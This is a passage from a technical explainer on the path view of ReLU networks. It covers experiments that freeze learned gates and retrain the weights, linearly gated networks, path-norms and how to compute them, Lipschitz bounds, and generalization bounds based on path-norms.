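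Now freeze the gates of a network with $d$ weight matrices, and draw each weight at random from $+\sigma$ and $-\sigma$, independently of the gates. The derivative of a path value with respect to any one of its $d$ weights is then $\pm\sigma^{d-1}$. On average over the random signs, products of derivatives from two different paths cancel, and each path's product with itself remains. The average tangent kernel is therefore

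$$d\,\sigma^{2(d-1)}K(x,x').$$

Lakshminarayanan and Singh proved that the tangent kernel converges to this expression as the width grows. What a very wide network with frozen gates learns therefore depends only on the inputs, the gates and the labels. The independence assumption fails in an ordinary ReLU network because the same weights set the gates and form the path values.

### Freezing the gates and retraining the weights

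To test networks of ordinary width, Lakshminarayanan and Singh used two networks with the same architecture. The gate network is a ReLU network that receives the image and determines the gates. The weight network, which makes the prediction, also receives the image, but each of its units multiplies its pre-activation by the gate of the corresponding unit in the gate network.

They compared several ways of training this pair. With random gates, they left the gate network at its random starting weights and trained only the weight network. With learned gates, they first trained the gate network as an ordinary ReLU network, froze it, and then trained the weight network from new random weights. They also trained both networks together, using a smooth gate between 0 and 1 because a hard gate has zero derivative and would pass no gradient to the gate network.

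The datasets were MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. The CIFAR-10 experiments used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of the image, with and without global pooling, a final step that averages each filter's output over all positions. SGD and Adam are two standard training algorithms. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

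| Network and data | Algorithm | Random gates | Learned gates, new weights | Both trained together | Ordinary ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | SGD | 95.85 | 97.10 | 97.86 | 97.85 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Adam | 96.02 | 97.82 | 98.22 | 98.14 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 58.92 | 63.06 | 63.21 | 67.02 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 64.86 | 71.40 | 69.45 | 72.43 |
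| Convolutional with pooling, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 67.36 | 78.52 | 74.57 | 78.90 |
| Convolutional with pooling, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 67.09 | 79.68 | 77.12 | 80.32 |

In the last row, random gates gave about 67% accuracy. Learned gates with entirely new weights gave 79.7%, close to the ordinary network's 80.3%. Lakshminarayanan and Singh concluded that the gates store almost all the useful information.

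The other rows support this conclusion less consistently. With pooling, learned gates closed at least 95% of the gap between random gates and the ordinary network. Without pooling, they closed 86% of it under Adam but only about half under SGD. On MNIST the gap is only about two percentage points, so learned gates can add little.

The independence assumption made almost no difference. Random gates gave 67.08% when the weight network started from the same random weights as the gate network, as it in effect does in an ordinary ReLU network, and 67.09% when the two started from independent weights.

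The gates also improved during training. Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained the convolutional network with pooling for 60 epochs (passes through the training data) and copied its gates every ten epochs. New weights trained on the gates from epoch 10 reached 72% accuracy, and accuracy rose with each later copy, to 79.43% at epoch 60. The kernel method that corresponds to an infinitely wide network of this kind reaches 77.43%. In that limit the gates hardly change during training, so gate learning is a plausible reason why ordinary networks do better than infinitely wide ones.

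Some evidence links the gates to the labels more directly. Lakshminarayanan and Singh tracked $y^\top \hat K^{-1}y$ for images of the digits 4 and 7. Here $\hat K$ is the normalized matrix of path-kernel values for 200 images, and $y$ lists their labels as $+1$ or $-1$. The quantity is small when the main patterns of similarity in the kernel match the labels, and it fell during training. They also cite a 2014 study by Srivastava and colleagues, which found that images of the same class activate more similar sets of units than images of different classes.

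A path feature contains the input coordinate as well as the gates, so these accuracies do not show how much the gates contribute on their own. To isolate the gates, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021) trained the gate and weight networks together but fed the weight network a constant 1 instead of the image, so the image could influence the prediction only through the gates. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) did not change significantly.

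They then shuffled the gates between layers. For example, gates computed in the first layer of the gate network might control the third layer of the weight network. The path kernel is a product over layers, and a product does not depend on the order of its factors, so the theory predicts no drop in performance. They tried all 23 possible reorderings of four convolutional layers and found no significant difference. This is hard to explain if the weight network builds up increasingly complex features layer by layer.

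In 2017, Kawaguchi and colleagues separated gates from weights by first training an ordinary network on a small part of the data, then making a second copy of its weights. One copy stayed frozen and set the gates, while the other continued training on the full dataset. The smallest share of the data they used in the first phase was 5%, which was 3,000 digits or 2,500 photographs.

Ordinary training reached 99.47% accuracy on MNIST without data augmentation and 92.89% on CIFAR-10. Kawaguchi and colleagues described the two-phase accuracies as competitive even when the first phase used very little data, and MNIST required less first-phase data than CIFAR-10. Learning useful gates may therefore take far fewer examples than learning the final weights. However, this evidence is weaker than the evidence from retraining with new weights, because the second phase started from the first-phase weights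 and so kept the results of that training.

### How much the trained weights do

Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz took nearly the opposite view in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity* (2019). As Lakshminarayanan and Singh describe their work, they tested the hypothesis that ReLU networks succeed mainly because training adjusts the weights (the linear part) rather than the gates. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, ordinary ReLU networks did only marginally better than networks with one hidden layer whose gates came from fixed random filters. Adding a random search for better gates closed that gap.

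The table above partly supports them. On MNIST, random gates came within about two points of the ordinary network's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, the network with pooling reached 67% with random gates and 80% with learned gates. Trained weights on random gates therefore supplied 57 of the 70 points above chance. Learned gates supplied the other 13, a larger share than on MNIST, which is the easier dataset.

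The two findings are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Fiat and colleagues found that weights can do quite well with untrained gates, especially on easy data. Lakshminarayanan and Singh found that keeping the learned gates and discarding the weights loses very little accuracy, provided that new weights can be trained on the full labelled dataset. Neither result shows that the weights are unimportant, because the experiments let new weights adapt to the gates but never required new gates to adapt to a fixed set of trained weights.

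The gate network computes the gates for every new image with its own trained weights, so the gates are also not a store of knowledge separate from the weights. The finding is that trained weights contribute more by controlling the gates than through their particular path values, which can be replaced with little loss in performance. When Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained both networks together on MNIST, the gate network and the weight network made contributions of similar size to the tangent kernel. The researchers took this as a sign that both may matter equally.

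Small image classifiers suit this kind of test because researchers can retrain them many times, changing one factor at a time. The experiments refute the idea that gates are merely random switches. But accuracy is a coarse measure, because a network with retrained weights may match the original's score while misclassifying different images. The experiments also don't show how learning is divided between gates and weights in a language model, which has to learn far more than ten classes and whose attention layers select information without ReLU gates.

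### Linear gates and paths as experts

The gates of a deep ReLU network are hard to interpret because each depends on all the gates in the layers before it. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021) therefore proposed the deep linearly gated network, in which the gate network has no ReLUs. Each of its pre-activations is a linear function of the input, so each gate is on in one half of the input space and off in the other. The weight network works as before.

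The simplification lowers accuracy somewhat. Lakshminarayanan and Singh compared the simplified model with two large image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-110, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and it reached at least 83.5% of their accuracy. A gate network with ReLUs came within about three points, so the nonlinearity inside the gate computation accounts for most of the difference.

In *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yadav, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan (2024) used these networks to study how gates change during training. They treat each path as an expert whose weights make a linear prediction and whose gates determine the inputs for which that prediction counts. In a ReLU network, the set of inputs for which a path is active can be irregular. In one of their examples, which has a single input, a path is active from 0.5 to 1.5 and from 2.5 to 3.5, but not in between. A tiny change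 in one parameter can also alter such a set drastically. With linear gates, the set is always an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden layer, and is therefore convex.

A simple convolutional network on CIFAR-10 reached 73.2% accuracy with linear gates and 72.2% with ordinary ReLUs. With every gate permanently on, which makes the network linear, accuracy was 40.8%. Linear gates did worse than ReLUs in deeper networks. With ResNet-110, they reached 89% on CIFAR-10 and 67% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94% and 73% for ReLUs.

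Yadav and colleagues trained small networks on points around a circle, with a target value that varied slowly along one half and quickly along the other. In both ReLU and linearly gated networks, far more paths became active on the slowly varying half. This pattern appeared early, when the training error had only fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, and then changed little. A linearly gated network took more than 2,000 epochs to fit the data with random gates held fixed, compared with about 200 when the gates were trained.

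Yadav and colleagues repeated the comparison on Fashion-MNIST after making half of it harder. They kept the labels of five classes, split the images of the other five into 25 clusters, and gave each cluster one of five labels at random. The networks again had more active paths for the easy images than for the hard ones. They regard this as a weakness of gradient training, which assigns the most resources to the part of the task that needs them least. Their evidence is limited to small problems, but it gives "learned gates" a more concrete meaning, which is that training determines how many paths are active in each part of the input space.

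### Training the path values directly

If useful gates emerge early, one could stop training them and train only the path values. Mestre, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method in *GLAI*. To measure whether the gates have settled, they compare path activities in consecutive epochs. For each path, they sum the absolute value of its starting coordinate over the sample inputs on which its activity changed, then divide by the number of samples. The average of this quantity over all paths levelled off well before the weights did.

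The method first trains a ReLU network with half the usual number of hidden units for a limited time, then freezes its gates. Each path value then becomes a separate parameter, so all eight path values in the earlier example could vary independently. Because the output is linear in the path values, the second phase fits a linear model to the path features.

Because there are so many paths, Mestre and colleagues score each one by its absolute path value times the average size of its path feature, and discard those with the lowest scores. The average change in the output is at most the sum of the discarded scores. In one of their experiments, the ordinary network had 901,000 parameters. The half-size network had 225,000 parameters and about 13 million path values, and they kept 5.2% of the path values so that the parameters and kept values together also numbered 901,000.

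They tested the method on small networks with one hidden layer, placed on top of large pretrained models with frozen weights. The table compares an ordinary ReLU network, their method and a plain linear layer in this position. Speed-ups are relative to the ordinary network and include the time spent training the gates. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Task and measure | Ordinary network | Free path values | Linear layer | Speed-up, free path values | Speed-up, linear layer |
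|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet photographs, accuracy | 88.05% | 90.75% | 90.57% | 2.54 | 1.32 |
| Text topics, accuracy | 97.70% | 97.89% | 95.44% | 3.50 | 2.68 |
| Unlabelled photographs, loss × 10⁴ | 1.63 | 1.70 | 3.00 | 1.05 | 0.81 |
| Unlabelled text, loss | 0.209 | 0.159 | 0.181 | 1.56 | 2.30 |
| Handwritten characters from few examples, accuracy | 90.00% | 96.67% | 95.33% | 1.85 | 1.07 |
| News topics from few examples, accuracy | 52.50% | 48.33% | 51.67% | 0.92 | 1.39 |

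On average, training was 1.92 times as fast as for the ordinary network, and the improvements in both speed and score were statistically significant across all runs. The linear layer has no gates, yet it nearly matched the new method on the pet photographs and slightly beat it on the news topics. Neither its speed nor its score differed significantly from the new method's at the 5% level. The pretrained models had probably already done most of the difficult processing, so the gates could add little. The comparison with the ordinary network is also imperfect, because Mestre and colleagues used SGD for the ordinary networks and Adam for the path values, with different amounts of regularization.

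Early freezing may also be riskier when a network has to learn its features from scratch. In Lakshminarayanan and Singh's convolutional network, gates from epoch 10 gave 72% accuracy, while gates from epoch 60 gave more than 79%. Depth is also an obstacle. For a network with four hidden layers of 128 units each, Mestre and colleagues calculate that one could keep only about 0.004% of the paths without exceeding the original number of parameters. They recommend the method mainly for shallow networks and leave its use inside transformers to future work.

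## Path-norms: how they are defined and computed

A path-norm reduces the path vector to a single number that measures how large the path values are. Neyshabur and colleagues introduced it in 2015 as

$$\|\Phi\|_q=\Big(\sum_p|\phi_p|^q\Big)^{1/q},\qquad q\ge 1,$$

where $p$ runs over all paths. The L1 path-norm ($q=1$) is the sum of the absolute path values, and the L2 path-norm ($q=2$) is the root of the sum of their squares. The eight-path network has path values 2, −1, −2, −2, 2, −1, 1 and 1, so its L1 path-norm is 12 and its L2 path-norm is $\sqrt{20}\approx 4.47$.

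The path-norm was defined this way because a large weight matters only if its effect can reach the output. Suppose a hidden unit has an incoming weight of 1,000, but all its outgoing weights are zero. The sum of squared weights is then at least a million, although the unit has no effect on the output. Every path through the unit has value zero, so the unit adds nothing to the path-norm.

Reusing a unit does not lower the path-norm compared with duplicating it. In the eight-path network, $u_1$ feeds both $v_1$ and $v_2$. Replacing $u_1$ with two copies, one for each, leaves the eight path values and the norm unchanged. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that, if width is unlimited, any function has a representation with the smallest possible path-norm in which each hidden unit feeds only one other unit. They regarded this as a shortcoming, because people expect the early layers of a deep network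 to compute features that many later units share.

### Computing the norm in one forward pass

As with counting active paths, a single forward pass is enough to compute a path-norm. For the L1 path-norm, replace every weight and bias by its absolute value, set every input to 1, run the network and add up its outputs. For other values of $q$, raise the absolute values to the power $q$ before the pass and take the $q$-th root of the total. For a layered network without biases, Biswas (2024), in *Hidden Synergy*, writes the L1 case as a matrix product,

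$$\|\Phi\|_1=\mathbf 1^\top|W_L|\,|W_{L-1}|\cdots|W_1|\,\mathbf 1,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The table gives the values of the units during three such passes through the eight-path network.

| Weights in the pass | $u_1$, $u_2$ | $v_1$, $v_2$ | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 2, 3 | 7, 5 | 12 | L1 path-norm 12 |
| Squares | 2, 5 | 13, 7 | 20 | L2 path-norm $\sqrt{20}$ |
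| All equal to 1 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 8 | 8 paths |

The last row counts the paths. Lebeurrier and colleagues used such a pass to count those from pixels to outputs in convolutional networks.

To prove this, we write the modified network's output as a sum over paths. The network's weights and inputs are all non-negative, so its pre-activations are too, and we can set every gate to 1 (a gate can take either value when its pre-activation is zero). Every path is then active and contributes the product of the modified weights along it, which is $|\phi_p|^q$.

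Gonon and colleagues found that the procedure fails for networks with max-pooling. For example, if two inputs feed a max-pooling unit through weights of 1, and the unit feeds the output through another weight of 1, there are two paths, each of value 1, so the L1 path-norm is 2. But the pass outputs $\max(1,1)=1$, because the pooling unit keeps only one of its incoming signals. The fix is to replace each max-pooling unit, for this pass only, with a unit that adds its incoming signals and applies no nonlinearity. When $q$ is not 1, the implicit weights in average-pooling must also be raised to the power $q$. An average of four signals has weights of 1/4, which become 1/16 in a pass for the L2 path-norm.

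With these corrections, the method works for standard image networks. *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computation takes 15 milliseconds on one graphics processor for ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. For toy networks, Verbockhaven provides software that computes the path vector itself and its derivatives.

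### A limit on the steepest slope

The L1 path-norm limits how fast the output can change when the input changes. The exact limit is the function's Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest number $K$ such that

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le K\,\|x-x'\|_\infty$$

for all inputs $x$ and $x'$. Here $\|x-x'\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any single input coordinate. Other ways of measuring distance give other constants. A ReLU network is linear within each region, so its Lipschitz constant is the size of its steepest gradient in any region, as *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) explains for Euclidean distance. For the distance used here, the size of a gradient is the sum of the absolute slopes, because the worst change moves every coordinate by the same amount in whichever direction raises the output.

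The eight-path network is steepest in the region containing $(2,1)$, where the function is $-3x_1+3x_2$. The Lipschitz constant is therefore $3+3=6$. For example, moving from $(2,1)$ to $(1.5,1.5)$ changes each coordinate by 0.5 and the output by 3, from −3 to 0.

No region can have a slope above the L1 path-norm. The slope with respect to $x_i$ is the sum of the values of the active paths from $x_i$, so its absolute value is at most the sum of the absolute values of all paths from $x_i$. Adding over the inputs gives

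$$\sum_i\Big|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|\le\sum_p|\phi_p|=\|\Phi\|_1 .$$

This bound covers two inputs in the same region. If they lie in different regions, the straight line between them crosses finitely many boundaries. Because the function is continuous, we can apply the bound to each piece of the line and add the results. Gonon and colleagues proved this for general ReLU graphs. For a network with several outputs, they compute a path-norm for each output separately. The largest of these bounds the change in any one output, and their sum bounds the total change.

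Bias paths count towards the path-norm, but they have no effect on slopes. Giving $u_2$ a bias of 2 adds two paths of value −2, which raises the L1 path-norm from 12 to 16, but 12 is still a valid upper bound on the slope. Biswas notes that one can leave out the biases when computing the Lipschitz bound.

The bound also holds for some networks without ReLUs. *Efficient Proximal Mapping of the 1-path-norm of Shallow Networks* (Latorre, Rolland and colleagues, 2020) proves it for networks with one hidden layer and any differentiable activation function whose slope stays between 0 and 1, such as softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. In the derivative of such a network, each path value is multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 for each unit it passes, which cannot increase its size. Biswas states the result for any depth. Rescaling these networks still leaves their path-norm unchanged, but it changes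 the function they compute.

The L2 path-norm gives no such guarantee. If 100 identical hidden units each compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the output sums them, the slope is 100 for positive $x$. The L1 path-norm is also 100, but the L2 path-norm is only 10.

Researchers use upper bounds because the Lipschitz constant is hard to compute. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, and that with two hidden layers, approximating it within any given factor is also NP-hard. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) proved an earlier hardness result for approximation. It also gave an exact method based on mixed-integer programming, but the method's running time can grow very quickly with network size.

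### Products of layer norms

A more common way to bound the Lipschitz constant treats each layer separately. A layer's weight matrix can multiply the largest change in its inputs by at most its largest absolute row sum, which is the matrix's operator norm for the distance used here. A ReLU never enlarges a change, so the product of these norms over all layers bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. In the eight-path network, the absolute row sums are 2 and 3 in the first layer, 3 and 2 in the second, and 2 at the output, so the bound is $3\cdot3\cdot2=18$.

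The one-pass computation shows why this product is at least as large as the path-norm. After the first layer, the pass has the values 2 and 3, but the product uses 3 for both units. The second layer turns 2 and 3 into 7 and 5, while the product allows $3\cdot3=9$ for each. At the output, the pass gives $7+5=12$ and the product gives $9+9=18$. For one hidden layer and one output, the two bounds are

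$$\sum_j|v_j|\,r_j\ \le\ \Big(\sum_j|v_j|\Big)\max_j r_j ,$$

where $v_j$ is the outgoing weight of unit $j$ and $r_j$ is the sum of its absolute incoming weights. Latorre and colleagues point out that the two sides are equal only if all the $r_j$ are equal (ignoring units with no effect on the output).

Rescaling can make the difference much larger. Multiply the incoming weights of $u_2$ by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The matrices become

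$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\20&-10\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&-0.1\\1&0.1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_3=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The largest row sums are now 30, 2.1 and 2, and their product is 126. The network's function and its Lipschitz constant of 6 have not changed, and neither has any path value, so the path-norm is still 12.

| Measure | Original weights | After rescaling $u_2$ |
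|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 6 | 6 |
| L1 path-norm | 12 | 12 |
| Product of largest row sums | 18 | 126 |

Gonon and colleagues give a network whose path-norm is zero while the product is arbitrarily large. It needs only two hidden units. One has an incoming weight of $M$ and an outgoing weight of 0, and the other has an incoming weight of 0 and an outgoing weight of $M$. No signal reaches the output, but the product is $M^2$.

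Rescaling can also lower the product, though never below the path-norm. Gonon and colleagues describe a procedure that lowers it to exactly the path-norm. Working through the hidden units in order from the inputs, it divides each unit's incoming weights and bias by the sum of their absolute values and multiplies the unit's outgoing weights by the same number. In the eight-path network, it divides by 2 and 3 in the first hidden layer and by 7 and 5 in the second, which are the numbers from the one-pass computation. The absolute values of each hidden unit's incoming weights then sum to 1, and the output's incoming weights become 7 and −5, so the product of the largest row sums is $1\cdot1\cdot12=12$.

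For a layered network with one output and no biases, the path-norm is therefore the smallest value that the product can take over all rescalings. (With dead units like the two above, rescaling may only approach this value.) The same is true for other values of $q$ if the row sums are replaced with the $L_q$ norms of each unit's incoming weights. Neyshabur and colleagues proved this equivalence in 2015. *Path-SGD* states it for a popular regularizer called the max-norm, which is the largest norm of incoming weights at any unit in the network. The path-norm is the smallest value, over all rescalings, of the max-norm raised to the power of the number of layers. The original eight-path network has a max-norm of 3, whose cube is 27. Spreading the weight evenly over the three layers reduces the max-norm to $\sqrt[3]{12}\approx2.29$, whose cube is 12.

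The max-norm version fails if the network has paths of different lengths. Adding an edge of weight 5 from $x_1$ straight to the output raises the path-norm of the example to 17. This edge touches no hidden unit, so rescaling cannot shrink it, and the output's incoming norm always exceeds 5. The smallest possible max-norm is then about 5.41, whose cube is about 158. For a network without biases, Gonon and colleagues restore the equivalence by multiplying the incoming norms of all the units after the input on each path and taking the largest product over all paths. For the example with the extra edge, this gives $3\cdot3\cdot7=63$ with the original weights and 17, the path-norm, after their rescaling procedure.

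Latorre and colleagues call it the worst case when the path-norm equals the product, because the path-norm then offers no improvement. Biswas designed networks in which the two are always equal. All the units in a hidden layer share the same trainable incoming norm, so the path-norm is the product of these shared norms, one per hidden layer, and the total norm of the output weights. This makes the path-norm very quick to compute, and equality is the best case for the product, which is otherwise larger than the path-norm.

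### Why the path-norm exceeds the slope

The eight-path network has a path-norm of 12, twice its Lipschitz constant. The path-norm is larger partly because it sums absolute values, so paths with opposite signs don't cancel, and partly because it includes every path as if all were active at once. The table shows the two effects separately for the network's five linear regions.

| Example input | Function on its region | Sum of absolute values of active paths | Sum of absolute slopes |
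|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | $-3x_1+3x_2$ | 12 | 6 |
| (3, −2) | $-3x_1$ | 5 | 3 |
| (1, 3) | $x_1+x_2$ | 6 | 2 |
| (1, −3) | $-2x_1+x_2$ | 3 | 3 |
| (−2, 1) | $0$ | 0 | 0 |

In the steepest region, all eight paths are active, so the whole gap between 12 and 6 comes from paths with opposite signs cancelling. The paths from $x_1$ have values 2, −1, −2 and −2, which sum to −3, while their absolute values sum to 7. The paths from $x_2$ sum to 3, and their absolute values sum to 5. Around $(1,3)$, half the paths are off, which lowers the sum of absolute values from 12 to 6, and cancellation then reduces the slope to 2.

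Either effect can occur alone. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ always outputs zero, but its L1 path-norm is 2, and multiplying both outgoing weights by a million raises the norm to two million. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ computes the absolute value of $x$, whose slope is 1 or −1, but the network's path-norm is also 2 because the norm adds two paths that are never active together. *What Survives of Path Norms?* acknowledges very loose bounds, including bounds on Lipschitz constants.

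The bound can be tightened if the architecture guarantees that certain paths are never active together. Biswas does this for networks with skip connections in which each unit sends its positive and negative parts through separate weights. At most one part is non-zero for any input, so the bound needs only the larger of the two absolute weights instead of their sum. For the absolute-value network, this gives the exact slope of 1. The bound could be tightened in a similar way for max-pooling. A pooling unit with nine inputs passes on only one, but the norm adds up the paths through all nine, and Gonon and colleagues note that this alone may make a bound nine times too large. They suggest that a better measure would average the slopes over the regions, weighted by how often inputs fall in each. This measure would depend on the data as well as the weights.

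Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm*, object that the path-norm also counts redundant paths, whose values can be computed from those of other paths by multiplication and division. They define a norm on only a basis of paths, whose values determine all the rest. Some basis values appear in denominators in these calculations, so the norm penalizes them for being too small as well as too large. Redundancy matters when counting a network's degrees of freedom, but the redundant paths must stay in the sum when bounding its slope, because they carry signal to the output like any others.

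## Generalization bounds based on path-norms

A model's generalization gap is the difference between its error on new data and its error on the training data. The path-norm limits how steep a network can be, and that limit alone bounds the gap, but only weakly. Gonon and colleagues note that the general bound for Lipschitz functions of $d$ inputs shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$ as the number of training examples $n$ grows. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, halving that bound would take $2^{784}$ times as much data. Bounds that use the path-norm directly shrink like $n^{-1/2}$, so halving them takes four times as much data.

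### Fitting random signs

If someone chose a model without looking at the training data, its error on that data would be a fair estimate of its error on new data. But training picks the weights that suit the training examples, so the error on them comes out too low. One remedy is to bound the gap for every function that training could have chosen. Kawaguchi and colleagues quote a standard result of this kind. If errors lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every function in the class has a gap of at most

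$$2\,\mathcal R_n+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\mathcal R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity of the errors. For a class $\mathcal F$ of functions and training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, this complexity is

$$\mathcal R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_{\varepsilon}\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i f(x_i)\Big].$$

Each $\varepsilon_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, decided by a fair coin. The supremum measures how well the best function in the class can match these random signs, and the expectation averages this over the coin tosses. The complexity is 0 for a class with only one function and 1 for a class of functions with values $\pm1$ that can produce every pattern of signs. In the second case, a good fit to the training data is no evidence of a good fit to new data. If the error changes no faster than the model's output, the complexity of the errors is at most that of the functions.

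Linear functions show how a norm can limit this quantity. Suppose that all inputs lie between −1 and 1 and that the absolute weights sum to at most $r$. The best match to the random signs puts all the weight on the one coordinate that happens to agree with them most. For any single coordinate, the average of $\varepsilon_i x_i$ has a typical size of at most $1/\sqrt n$, and the largest of the $d$ averages is only slightly bigger. The complexity is therefore at most

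$$r\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{n}}.$$

For 60,000 digits of 784 pixels, this is about $0.016\,r$. The number of weights appears only inside a logarithm.

The same idea can make the bound independent of the network's width. If the absolute values of a unit's incoming weights sum to 1, its pre-activation is a weighted average of the signals from earlier units, some with their signs flipped. An average cannot match random signs better than the best of the signals in it, so adding units to a layer does not help it fit noise. Older bounds based on the VC dimension, another measure of capacity, grow with the number of weights.

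Held-out data give a better estimate of a particular model's error than such a bound does. By a formula of Kawaguchi and colleagues, 10,000 validation images are enough to guarantee, with 90% probability, that a model's true error rate is less than eight percentage points above its validation error rate, even if the model was picked from a trillion candidates. Researchers instead use norm-based bounds to try to explain why large networks generalize at all, and which properties of the weights matter.

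### From an exponential to a square root

Neyshabur and colleagues proved the first bound in terms of the path-norm in 2015. It covers any acyclic ReLU network with one output whose longest path has $L$ edges and whose L1 path-norm is at most $r$. With inputs between −1 and 1 and no biases other than a constant input,

$$\mathcal R_n\le 2^{L}\,r\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2d)}{n}} .$$

The bound does not contain the width, but it doubles with each extra layer. The doubling comes from the method of proof, called peeling, which bounds the complexity of an $L$-layer network by that of an $(L-1)$-layer network and repeats until only the inputs remain. Neyshabur and colleagues used the contraction lemma to remove each layer of ReLUs, and their version of the lemma introduces a factor of 2 each time.

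They asked whether ReLU networks could avoid this factor, and showed by example that their own argument could not avoid it. In the example, two functions have the values $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ on three data points. Half the first minus half the second is $(0.5,-0.5,0)$, which a ReLU turns into $(0.5,0,0)$. No weighted average of the original two functions has these values, and including them raises the complexity by a twelfth. Because a ReLU layer can add complexity, a proof that tracks only this quantity must give a looser bound with every layer.

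But an exponential dependence on depth is implausible, as Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) argue with a simple case in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*. A chain of single ReLU units computes only a ReLU of a linear function, so lengthening the chain doesn't change the class of functions, provided that the product of the norms has the same limit.

Their solution was to peel the layers off an exponential of the complexity instead of the complexity itself. The argument is simplest when the absolute incoming weights of every unit sum to at most 1. Let $S_\ell$ be the largest value of $\sum_i\varepsilon_i f(x_i)$ that any function computed by $\ell$ such layers can reach, and let $\lambda$ be a positive number. As with linear functions, the best choice for the last layer puts all the weight on one earlier unit, with a plus or a minus sign. Whichever sign is better, the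 exponential is at most the sum of the exponentials for both signs. The two have the same average, because the coin tosses are symmetric, and this gives a factor of 2. The contraction lemma then removes the ReLU at no further cost, because a ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. Hence

$$\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda S_\ell}\le 2\,\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda S_{\ell-1}} .$$

After $L$ steps only the $d$ inputs remain, each with two possible signs, and

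$$\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda S_L}\le 2^{L}\cdot 2d\cdot e^{\lambda^2 n/2}.$$

The exponential function is convex, so $\lambda\,\mathbb E S_L$ is at most the logarithm of the left-hand side. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

$$\mathbb E S_L\le\frac{L\ln 2+\ln(2d)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda n}{2}.$$

Each layer still contributes a factor of 2, but inside the logarithm this factor adds $\ln 2$ instead of doubling the bound. Minimizing the right-hand side over $\lambda$ gives the bound $\sqrt{2n(L\ln2+\ln(2d))}$, which grows only like $\sqrt L$.

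For layered networks without biases, the bound of Golowich and colleagues is

$$\mathcal R_n\le 2R\,\sqrt{\frac{L+1+\ln d}{n}},$$

where $R$ is the product, over all layers, of the largest absolute row sums of the weight matrices. This is the product that bounds the Lipschitz constant layer by layer, and rescaling can make it arbitrarily large. It can also bring the exponential back, since $R=2^L$ if every layer has a largest row sum of 2.

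Golowich and colleagues also removed the explicit dependence on depth, under stronger assumptions. If the product of certain layer norms stays below a fixed limit and the network is not close to the zero function, at least one weight matrix must be close to rank 1. Replacing it with an exactly rank-1 matrix hardly changes the function, and everything after that layer depends on a single number. The resulting bound shrinks more slowly, roughly like $n^{-1/4}$. Gonon and colleagues question the assumption that layer norms are not too small, because networks with tiny norms can compute the zero function, which has no generalization gap if the error is zero for that function.

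Barron and Klusowski (2019), in *Complexity, Statistical Risk, and Metric Entropy of Deep Nets*, replaced the product $R$ with the path-norm by rescaling the network before peeling it. As before, the rescaling makes the absolute incoming weights of every hidden unit sum to 1. Barron and Klusowski then also divide the output's incoming weights by their total, which is the path-norm, and multiply the inputs by it instead. For the eight-path network, whose L1 path-norm is 12, the new matrices are

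$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\[2pt]\tfrac23&-\tfrac13\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac47&-\tfrac37\\[2pt]\tfrac25&\tfrac35\end{pmatrix},\quad W_3=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac7{12}&-\tfrac5{12}\end{pmatrix},$$

and the network receives $12x_1$ and $12x_2$. At $(2,1)$ it still returns −3. The absolute weights now act as probabilities. Walking backwards from the output and choosing each edge with these probabilities selects a path with probability $|\phi_p|/12$. For the path $x_1\to u_1\to v_1$, this is $\tfrac7{12}\cdot\tfrac47\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac16$, which matches its path value of 2.

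In this form the peeling argument applies directly, with inputs that are $r$ times as large:

$$\mathcal R_n\le r\,\sqrt{\frac{2\,(L\ln 2+\ln(2d))}{n}} .$$

The table gives the three bounds for the eight-path network with a million training examples. In the middle column, the incoming weights of $u_2$ are ten times as large and its outgoing weights a tenth as large, which raises $R$ from 18 to 126. In the last column, 17 extra layers copy the signals of $v_1$ and $v_2$, so the network has 20 layers but the same norms. All three networks compute the same function.

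| Bound | Original, 3 layers | After rescaling $u_2$ | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | 0.113 | 0.113 | 14,800 |
| Golowich and colleagues | 0.078 | 0.546 | 0.168 |
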